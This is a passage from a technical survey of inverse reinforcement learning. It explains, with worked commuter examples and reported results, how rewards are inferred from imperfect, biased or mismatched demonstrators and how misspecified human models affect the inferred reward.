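A mismatch between the demonstrator's system and the learner's can rule out simple cost functions. Suppose a disturbance x would shrink to 0.9x by itself in the demonstrator's system, and the demonstrator applies u = −0.2x to reduce it to 0.7x. In the learner's system, the disturbance would shrink to 0.5x by itself, so the learner has to apply u = +0.2x to reproduce the demonstrator's 0.7x, using effort to slow the recovery. No cost that penalises only disturbance and effort makes this optimal, so Nguyen and Dao add a term that multiplies x by u. With a cost of 0.83x² − 1.8xu + u², applying +0.2x is optimal.

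They prove that any control rule that keeps the system stable can be explained by some cost of this extended kind. The method therefore applies widely, but a perfect fit is no evidence of what the demonstrator wants. In the example, a cost of 0.106x² + u² explains the demonstrator's behaviour, but someone with that cost in the learner's system would reduce the disturbance to 0.44x, not 0.7x. The method transfers the demonstrator's behaviour rather than their goal.

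Nguyen and Dao seek robustness by choosing a single cost that keeps the controlled system close to the demonstrator's F on average over many random changes to the dynamics. They tested it on a simulated power system with three state variables. At the level of random change used in training, the learned cost produced less variable trajectories than the demonstrator's true cost, but a slightly larger average error. At two higher levels, the trajectories still varied less and the average errors were similar. These results measure consistency. The true cost by definition gives the best results by the demonstrator's own standard if the controller is optimised for each changed system.

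### When another demonstration is worth its cost

If the demonstrator is still available, the machine can ask for more evidence instead of choosing a level of caution. In the commuter example, a system that follows the posterior mean would gain almost nothing by asking, because it already takes the bridge, which is a mistake only if the commuter dislikes fast crossings. Knowing the reward for certain would raise its expected return from 0.854 to 0.856 a morning, or by about 0.5 over 250 working days. A system that follows the worst-case rule and takes the ring road would gain 0.856 a morning from the same knowledge.

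A little more evidence could change the decision of the 10% CVaR rule. If the commuter takes the bridge on both of the next two mornings, which has a probability of about one half, the CVaR of the bridge rises from −0.02 to 0.28.

A demonstration's usefulness also depends on whether the aim is to learn the reward or to act well. The posterior over the commuter's reward still has 38 per cent of the prior's entropy, so a researcher studying the commuter's tastes still has much to learn. Nearly all of this uncertainty is about whether a fast crossing is worth 2 or 0, which does not affect the choice of road because an indifferent commuter loses nothing by taking the bridge.

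*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a separate query rule for each aim. Reward-EIG requests a demonstration from the starting state that is expected to most reduce entropy about the reward. PAC-EIG chooses the starting state that is expected to most reduce entropy about whether the policy's action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative. The paper tests both against earlier risk-based and entropy rules. The risk-based rule, ActiveVaR, queries the state from which the policy's regret could be large, as measured by value at risk. The entropy rules query states where the demonstrator's action is hard to predict.

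Entropy rules can fail completely. One test environment contained a "jail" square that the agent cannot leave, where all actions are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses at random there, so its actions are unpredictable but reveal nothing about the reward. With the entropy rule for full trajectories, the agent queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Both information-gain rules led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

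On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, the best rule was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the policy often visits. By 50 queries its policy had no regret under the true reward. Unweighted PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had similar, higher regret because they queried squares that did not matter for these starting points. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the information-gain rules, and the policy improved as the estimate of the reward did.

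The paper also proves an upper bound on the expected number of queries PAC-EIG needs before its policy's return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best return. The bound is far too large to be useful in planning. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is more than a trillion queries.

Good queries also depend on a good posterior. In gridworld tests that used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 queries, Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, whereas AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one demonstration and chose each further starting point from 100 candidates. Choosing with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR worked substantially better than choosing at random.

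All these query experiments used simulated demonstrators that were equally reliable wherever the algorithm placed them. A person may be less reliable in the unusual situations that look most informative, because they have had little practice in them. If the machine assumes the same β everywhere, it will treat errors caused by inexperience as evidence of the person's preferences.

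## Can a reward be inferred from demonstrators who perform badly?

People perform badly for different reasons, and the reason affects what their behaviour reveals. A commuter who sometimes takes a wrong turn without thinking makes random errors. One who has never learned a short cut has limited skill, and misses it every time. One who always gives in to a bakery on the way has a systematic bias, which pushes choices in a predictable direction. With more data, random errors average out, but a missed short cut or a bias looks more and more like a preference. (False beliefs about traffic are another source of systematic error.)

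### How the assumed reliability changes the answer

In the Boltzmann model, β represents random error, and the analyst often has to choose its value. For the commuter who used the bridge on 8 mornings out of 10, where a fast crossing may be worth 2, 0 or −2, the posterior depends heavily on the assumed β.

| Assumed β | Posterior for 2 | Posterior for 0 | Posterior for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
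| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | under 0.001 |

Raising β from 1 to 3 lowers the posterior for r = 2 because the two ring-road trips become harder to explain. A commuter with r = 2 and β = 3 takes the ring road on only 5 per cent of mornings, compared with half for an indifferent commuter. Each ring-road trip therefore favours indifference by a factor of 10.5, while each bridge trip favours r = 2 by only 1.9. The eight bridge trips still outweigh the two ring-road trips, but only slightly.

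More data can correct a moderate error in β but not a large one. If the commuter kept taking the bridge at the same rate for 100 mornings, the posterior for r = 2 would rise to 0.99 with β = 3. With β = 5 it would fall to almost zero, and the analyst would become certain that someone who takes the bridge four times out of five doesn't care about it. In this example, the conclusion changes at a β of about 3.3.

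Assuming the wrong β does less harm if r can take any value, because β then only rescales the estimate. The best-fitting r is 2.77 with β = 1 and 0.92 with β = 3, so the analyst still infers the direction of the preference correctly but misjudges its size.

An analyst can also treat β as unknown. If β = 1 and β = 3 are equally likely beforehand, the ten mornings raise the probability of β = 1 to 0.73, and the posterior for r = 2 is 0.79. The analyst can estimate β and r together here only because the list of rewards fixes the scale. Otherwise the analyst needs to observe a choice in which part of the reward is known, such as the choice of route on Fridays, when the employer gives a bonus of 2 for arriving early. A commuter with r = 2 and β = 1 and a commuter with r = 1 and β = 2 both take the bridge on 73 per cent of ordinary mornings, but on Fridays the first takes it 88 per cent of the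 time and the second 95 per cent.

### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Datasets often combine demonstrators of different ability. Suppose three commuters all have r = 2 but have β equal to 0, 1 and 3, so they take the bridge on 50, 73 and 95 per cent of mornings. Standard maximum entropy IRL treats them as one person and learns to take the bridge 73 per cent of the time, which matches the average commuter but is worse than the best one.

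Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i two parameters of their own. The precision βᵢ represents random error, and the deviation εᵢ represents a bias in what the demonstrator pursues:

rᵢ(s, a) = (θ + εᵢ) · f(s, a)

Here f is a list of features and θ contains the true weights, which all demonstrators share. Let Gᵢ be the difference between the features that demonstrator i accumulated and those that the current model predicts. The algorithm, called IRLEED, changes the parameters in these directions:

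θ: Σᵢ βᵢ Gᵢ

εᵢ: βᵢ Gᵢ

βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ) · Gᵢ

Precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared reward. A demonstrator's β rises when they earn more reward, by their own standards, than the model predicts.

The algorithm needs a record of who produced each demonstration, but not of how skilled they are. However, the data cannot determine how to divide a demonstrator's reward into a shared part, θ, and a personal part, εᵢ, because adding the same amount to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all predicted behaviour unchanged. In the extreme case, θ is zero and the demonstrators' aims are unrelated to one another. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large values of εᵢ, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovering the true reward.

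The penalty amounts to an assumption about how mistakes are distributed. If three commuters act as if the bridge is worth 3, 1 and −1, a squared penalty puts the shared value at the average, 1. This is sensible if individual biases cancel out, but if all three undervalue the bridge by 1, the shared value will also be 1 too low.

In gridworlds with five simulated demonstrators each, IRLEED's policies improved on maximum entropy IRL by 30 per cent on average across 121 combinations of precision and bias. The improvement was largest for demonstrators who were precise but biased. In an offline version of Lunar Lander with imprecise, biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 34 per cent higher than the best demonstrator, while IQ-Learn scored 19 per cent lower.

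Beliaev and Pedarsani also mixed data from a trained agent with recordings of human players of two Atari games. The recordings differed from the agent's data in colours and timing, and were nearly useless on their own. Adding them to the agent's data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, while IQ-Learn barely improved. On the simulated hopper robot, IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn with a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, but the expert's demonstration alone gave better results than the mixture. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the gridworlds, so the other tests show better policies but not necessarily better rewards.

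### Learning from rankings

Someone who drives badly may still know which of their drives went best. Suppose a commuter ranks trips of 60, 50, 45 and 40 minutes, with the shortest best. Standard IRL would fit a reward that makes these trips nearly optimal. An analyst who instead fits a reward to the ranking can infer that the commuter wants short trips and would prefer a 25-minute trip to any in the log.

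In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher total rewards. T-REX assumes that the probability of one demonstration ranking above another follows the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β = 1 and the totals in place of Q-values.

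T-REX can learn the reward offline because it doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or the dynamics. Training a policy on that reward requires an environment or a model of one. To get enough training examples from a few demonstrations, T-REX compares short segments and assumes that a segment from a better demonstration is usually better.

The resulting policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration on simulated robots and Atari games. The robot demonstrations came from early in an agent's training, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. Human rankings would contain mistakes, but T-REX also did well when the researchers added substantial errors to the rankings. It could also learn from unranked recordings of an agent that gradually improved, by assuming that later attempts were better.

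Extrapolation depends on both the ranking and the form of the reward. A reward that stops rising at 40 minutes fits the four trips as well as one that keeps rising, so the ranking can't determine which is right.

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

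J(best) − J(demonstrations) > e + 2E / (1 − γ)

J is the return under the true reward, E is the largest error in the inferred reward of any state, and e measures how far the learned policy's accumulated features are from those of the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and E = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best return by more than 2. Returns can reach 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A worse demonstrator satisfies the condition more easily because they leave more room for improvement, but their behaviour may also make E larger.

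Brown and colleagues also removed the need for someone to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone, and assumes that more noise means worse performance. It then applies T-REX to the resulting ranking. If a commuter takes the bridge 73 per cent of the time, so does a clone without noise. The clone takes it 62 per cent of the time when half its choices are random, and 50 per cent when all of them are. D-REX would rank the clone without noise highest and the fully random one lowest, and infer that the bridge is better. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, its policies could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

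This assumption is reasonable when errors are random, but it can reverse the inferred preference when they come from a strong bias. Suppose a commuter likes fast crossings but, because of a bias, takes the bridge only 27 per cent of the time. Making half the choices random raises this to 38 per cent, which is an improvement. D-REX would treat the noisier choices as worse and infer that the commuter dislikes the bridge.

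*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces a Bayesian version, Bayesian REX, which produces a posterior over rewards instead of a single estimate. For each candidate reward, Bayesian REX only adds up the rewards along the recorded demonstrations, whereas PolicyWalk has to plan, so Bayesian REX can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. An analyst can use these samples to calculate how badly a policy might perform, which can reveal policies that exploit errors in the learned reward.

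### When the analyst knows how far each demonstrator falls short

Rankings show which demonstrators did better but not by how much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an upper limit on each weaker demonstrator's shortfall. It considers one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. The analyst knows that weaker expert i falls short of the optimal one by at most ξᵢ from any starting state.

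If an optimal commuter takes the bridge every morning, the bridge must be at least as good as the ring road, but its advantage could be any size. If a colleague with the same tastes always takes the ring road, and the analyst knows that the colleague loses an average of at most 1.5 in reward each morning by doing so, the bridge's advantage must lie between 0 and 1.5. If the colleague took the ring road on only 20 per cent of mornings, the same bound on the average loss would limit the advantage to 7.5.

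In general, let ζ(s, a) be how much worse action a is than the optimal expert's choice in state s, and let Nᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that expert i takes it. Expert i's shortfall is the sum of these losses, so a reward is feasible only if

Σ Nᵢ(s, a) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ

for every starting state. Each of these constraints is linear, which makes it easy to check whether a set of losses satisfies them. A weaker expert is most informative when they act very differently from the optimal one and still do nearly as well. An expert who copies the optimal one reveals nothing more, and neither does one whose bound is so large that any behaviour would satisfy it.

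Data from weaker experts cannot remove every ambiguity about the reward. For example, when p = 0.5, observing any mix of good and bad drivers in the same traffic cannot reveal whether the rewards for fast and jammed crossings are (2, 0) or (1, 1).

Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set takes at least as many samples as estimating the set for a single expert. It can take many more if the weaker experts rarely choose some actions. Their algorithm samples every state and action equally often, and needs about as few samples as any method could when the bounds are small enough. An analyst who has only recorded data cannot choose what to sample in this way.

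### Recovering the reward without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes the optimal expert. It gives every demonstrator k a declared bound ξₖ and keeps the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. To fix the scale, rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. A reward r is feasible if some function v, with one number for each state, satisfies

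v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every s and a

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ξₖ for every k

The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as the best return from state s. The second compares this upper bound with the return of demonstrator k, whose occupancy measure is dₖ. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear programming solver can handle them.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose three commuters each drive through the same three junctions, with two roads at each, and the wrong road always carries a penalty of 1. There are eight possible combinations of right roads. Each commuter makes exactly one mistake, at a different junction, and the analyst knows only that nobody makes more than one. The first commuter's route leaves four possibilities, the second reduces them to two, and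 the third leaves only the correct one, so the analyst can identify the best route even though no commuter drove it.

A new demonstrator shrinks the set of feasible rewards if and only if some reward in the set would make that demonstrator's shortfall larger than the declared bound. The paper also gives a simpler sufficient condition. If the earlier demonstrators visited n state-action pairs and the new one spends a fraction α of the time on other pairs, the set shrinks whenever the declared bound is below α/n. With n = 50 and α = 0.2, this threshold is 0.004. It is so small because the rewards have to add up to 1.

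Two theorems limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be. The error, called the gap, is the largest shortfall that the truly optimal policy would have under any reward still in the set. Both theorems assume that the declared bounds do not rule out the rewards the analyst wants to recover.

The first theorem applies when some demonstrator, or some weighted average of demonstrators, comes close to the optimal policy:

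gap ≤ Σ |d(s, a) − d*(s, a)| + ξ

Here d and ξ are the occupancy measure and bound of that demonstrator or average, and d* is the optimal occupancy measure. If the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

The second theorem doesn't need a demonstrator who is close to optimal. Consider any false reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires some demonstrator k and some reward r′ for which d* is optimal, with two properties. Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ must favour the optimal policy over demonstrator k, and k's shortfall under r′ must be within δ of the declared bound. The proof splits k's shortfall under the false reward into three parts:

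shortfall of d* under r̃ + Σ (r̃ − r′)(d* − dₖ) + shortfall of k under r′

The first part is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least ξₖ − δ. Their sum is more than ξₖ, so demonstrator k's constraint excludes the false reward. If this holds for every such reward, the gap is at most δ.

The bounds therefore need to be close to the demonstrators' real shortfalls. In the example with three junctions, allowing each commuter two mistakes instead of one would leave five of the eight possibilities. Allowing less than one would leave none, so the analyst would at least know that something is wrong. But if the analyst declares the first commuter perfect and allows the others three mistakes each, the only remaining possibility is the first commuter's route, including the mistake, and the analyst gets no sign of the error.

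### Portals and arithmetic tools

The paper reports tests of the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that transport the agent elsewhere. The demonstrators did not know how to use every portal, and took the best route they could with the ones they knew. In one test, demonstrator k knew k portals, so each new demonstrator was better than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The table gives the average shortfall, over 20 random maps, of the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward.

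| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method, 1 demonstrator | Feasible-set method, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew one portal, maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it fitted a reward to the pooled behaviour, and most demonstrators missed any given portal. The feasible-set method combined what each demonstrator did well.

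The comparison has two weaknesses. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, so a low score does not by itself show that the reward would produce good behaviour. The feasible-set method also had extra information, in the form of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse than the average demonstrator. It chose the reward in the set that maximised the difference in return between the two, which rules out constant rewards. The maximum entropy method had no such baseline.

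The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever a different tool was needed. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, the share rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

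This is a better test of the reward, because a constant reward would gain nothing. But the baseline consisted entirely of placeholders, so the method learned in advance which parts of the demonstrations to discount. The model also preferred the perfect answer in only 75 per cent of cases.

The paper also constructs cases in which the alternatives fail. Suppose one commuter nearly always takes the bridge, which is the right choice, while many others always take the ring road, and the bounds for those others are so loose that they exclude nothing. The feasible-set method ignores the others, but maximum entropy IRL with fixed, positive values of β favours the ring road if enough commuters take it. This argument doesn't cover IRLEED, which estimates β from the data.

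In the counterexample for T-REX, one commuter takes the bridge, two nearly always take the ring road, and one takes the ferry. The ranking only places each of the first three above the ferry passenger, so T-REX gives all the reward to the ring road, which appears in more of the higher-ranked trips. T-REX would favour the bridge if the ranking also placed the bridge driver above the two ring-road drivers.

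The main practical weakness is that the analyst must know the bounds. Both experiments used 0.1 for every demonstrator, regardless of what that demonstrator knew. The paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but an analyst who doesn't know the reward may have no good way to measure performance. For racing drivers, lap times could supply the bounds, because everyone agrees that faster is better. Judging how far someone falls short of their own values is much harder, because the analyst would first have to know what those values are.

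### Building a known bias into the model

If the analyst knows which bias a demonstrator has, they can replace the optimal or Boltzmann planner with one that has the same bias. A common example is hyperbolic discounting. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but would take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. Dividing the value of a reward by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in days, reproduces both choices, which discounting by a constant factor γ cannot do.

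Suppose the ring road is slightly more pleasant than the bridge but passes a bakery. Stopping gives an immediate pleasure of 3 and a penalty of 5 an hour later, when the commuter arrives late. If the commuter divides each value by 1 + t, where t is the delay in hours, stopping is worth 3 − 5/2 = 0.5 at the bakery door. An hour earlier, at home, it is worth 3/2 − 5/3 = −0.17. A "naive" commuter therefore takes the ring road, planning not to stop, and stops anyway. A "sophisticated" commuter foresees this and takes the bridge. An analyst who assumed optimal choices would conclude that the naive commuter cares little about being late and that the sophisticated one prefers the bridge for its own sake.

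Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, cite Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) as an example of IRL that accounts for myopia and hyperbolic discounting. They also explain why assuming the wrong bias is dangerous. A student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through the night and misses the deadline has made a planning error. An analyst who assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might wrongly infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

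### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how the demonstrator plans instead of assuming a particular bias. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes an environment and a reward and returns a policy. The planner and the reward cannot both be inferred from behaviour alone, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. They therefore assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions.

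One algorithm learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. The other has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour.

They tested both on 14-by-14 gridworlds with 12 types of simulated demonstrator. The table shows the reward obtained by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods use the same kind of neural network. The last uses an exact planner that assumes nearly optimal behaviour.

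| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
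| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. But for demonstrators without random noise, the exact planner did even better, despite modelling their biases incorrectly. The neural network's planning errors lowered the scores more than the wrong assumption did. The exact planner failed badly on several noisy demonstrators, so its high scores depended on choices nearly free of random error.

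When no rewards were known, the second algorithm had to assume that demonstrators were near-optimal. Without initial training on an optimal agent, it obtained only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. The experiments also used 8,000 demonstrated policies from each type of demonstrator, with the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues consider this consistency a strong assumption for people, who may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. They conclude that a practical method will need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

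### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

A bias can make behaviour more informative if the analyst models it correctly. Suppose the ring road is worth 1.5 to the commuter, and a fast bridge crossing is worth either 1 or 2. The bridge is fast half the time, so taking it is worth 0.5 or 1 on average. A rational commuter always takes the ring road in either case, so the analyst learns nothing from that choice about the value of a fast crossing.

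*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models an optimist as someone who multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of ω times its value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With ω = 1, the commuter thinks the bridge is fast 73 per cent of the time if a fast crossing is worth 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2, making the bridge seem worth 0.73 or 1.76. The optimist takes it only in the second case, so one morning's choice shows which value is correct. An analyst who assumed a rational commuter would conclude from the same bridge trip that a fast crossing is worth at least 3.

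Chan and colleagues measure how informative behaviour is by the mutual information between the reward θ and the policy π:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the entropy of the prior, and H(θ | π) is the average entropy that remains after observing the policy π. In some problems, a rational policy provably reveals nothing about the reward, while a biased one reveals it completely. Boltzmann noise can have the same effect.

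They then simulated several biases, including optimism, short planning horizons and loss aversion, in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour at one or more strengths. At many other strengths, biased behaviour was less informative, so the result doesn't mean that biased people are generally easier to understand.

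A driving simulation showed the same effect. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed, so their behaviour removed almost none of the uncertainty about which of four rewards they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour removed half the uncertainty.

These benefits depend on how the demonstrator is modelled. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Models with the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than the Boltzmann assumption, as did models that confused two forms of short-sightedness. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also found that small errors in the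 model caused only small errors in the inferred reward under various simulated biases, provided certain conditions were likely to hold.

All of this evidence about biases comes from simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that a test on real people would need to compare the inferred rewards with those people's true rewards. Researchers would have to infer the true rewards from behaviour or from what people report, using assumptions about the same biases they were trying to test.

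## How wrong can the answer be if the model of the demonstrator is wrong?

No behavioural model describes a person exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error in the model, known as misspecification, does. Theorems published between 2022 and 2024 give different but compatible answers, because they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Some show that an arbitrarily small error in the model can reverse the inferred preferences. Another shows that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward shrinks as the model improves.

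### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. The analyst assumes a model f, while the demonstrator really follows g. With unlimited data, the analyst observes the policy g(R) that the true reward R produces, and infers some reward R′ that would produce the same policy under f:

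f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is ε-robust to g if, when the demonstrator follows g, the reward R′ inferred using f is always within a distance ε of the true reward R. The full definition also requires that the same bound hold when the demonstrator follows f, that f be able to produce every policy that g produces, and that f and g differ.

Suppose a fast crossing is worth 2 to the commuter, a jam is worth 0, and β = 1. The bridge is fast half the time, but the commuter believes the chance is 40 per cent, and so takes the bridge on 69 per cent of mornings. An analyst who assumes the commuter's belief is accurate and knows that a jam is worth 0 will infer that a fast crossing is worth 1.6. The error is modest, but judging it requires a way to measure the distance between rewards.

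### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) can be a misleading measure of how much two rewards differ. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing any choice. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures that avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate use the following version.

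1. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which never affect the ranking of policies, take the one with the smallest length. Call it c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its length to get s(R). If the length is zero, leave it unchanged.
3. The distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between their standardised versions:

   d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

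The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice between roads whose outcomes are certain, the first step subtracts the average value. The table compares several commuters with one who values the bridge, ring road and ferry at 2, 1 and 0.

| Values of bridge, ring road, ferry | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
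|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 0 | 221 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 3, 0, 3 | 3.32 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.83 | 1 |

The STARC distance also limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose a machine switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under the inferred reward R₂. The loss under the true reward R₁ is then at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

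where J₁ is the return under R₁ and U is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856 for a STARC measure, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. Estimating the distance from samples was less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected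 order.

### Errors that do little harm

With unlimited data, any error in the Boltzmann model's β only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies does not change. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that the same holds for the weight on randomness in the maximum causal entropy model.

The theorem assumes that the rescaled reward is among those the analyst considers. It wasn't in the earlier example, where assuming β = 5 made the analyst certain that the commuter was indifferent. The theorem also assumes that the same β applies everywhere, which may not be true of people in unfamiliar situations.

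If the analyst only needs to know which actions are best, the Boltzmann model can be much less accurate and still give the right answer. Skalse and Abate prove that it correctly identifies the optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose the bridge is the best route and the commuter takes it on half of all mornings. On the other mornings, the commuter takes the ring road more often than the ferry out of habit. The analyst will correctly infer that the bridge is best, but may be wrong about which of the other two is better.

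A demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model can violate this condition. Suppose the bridge is worth 0.5 and the ring road splits into two branches worth 0 each. With β = 1, this commuter takes the ring road 55 per cent of the time because it offers more options. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the ring road is better. The optimality model is more fragile and tolerates no misspecification, even if the analyst only wants to know which policies are optimal.

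Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper gives the exact condition for preserving the ranking of all policies approximately. Boltzmann inference is ε-robust to a demonstrator if and only if, for every possible reward, the demonstrator behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward is within ε of it. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues used a similar assumption to extend their analysis of active IRL to imperfect demonstrators. For a demonstrator whose true β differs from the assumed one, they bound the shortfall from the behaviour the learner considers ideal. The bound is proportional to

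(true β / assumed β − 1)²

An error of 50 per cent in β therefore allows a shortfall 25 times as large as an error of 10 per cent does. This result also requires the rescaled reward to stay within the limits the learner sets.

### Small errors in predicted behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that even if a behavioural model's predictions are always nearly right, the preferences inferred with it can be almost the opposite of the true ones. For any continuous model, meaning one in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, there are rewards for which this happens, however strict the limit on the error in predicted behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

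This is because opposite rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. If the bridge is worth 0.01, the commuter takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and if it is worth −0.01, on 49.75 per cent. An analyst whose model is wrong by half a percentage point can mistake one reward for the other. Even with a perfect model, the analyst could make the same mistake if the log were too short, and would need about 150,000 mornings to be confident that an observed share of 50.25 per cent reflected a true share above half.

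Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds whenever the analyst allows every reward of some fixed length. Suppose one commuter values a fast crossing at 100 and a jam at −99.98, and another values them at 99.98 and −100. Both care strongly about traffic, and their rewards have the same length, but the bridge is worth 0.01 to the first and −0.01 to the second.

This result does not necessarily imply serious harm, because STARC measures losses relative to the range of possible returns. It therefore counts a reversed preference as the largest possible error even if the person hardly cares. Either of these commuters loses 0.01 a morning by taking the wrong road. As long as the environment stays the same, mistakes about someone who is nearly indifferent do little absolute harm.

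### A one-point error in the dynamics

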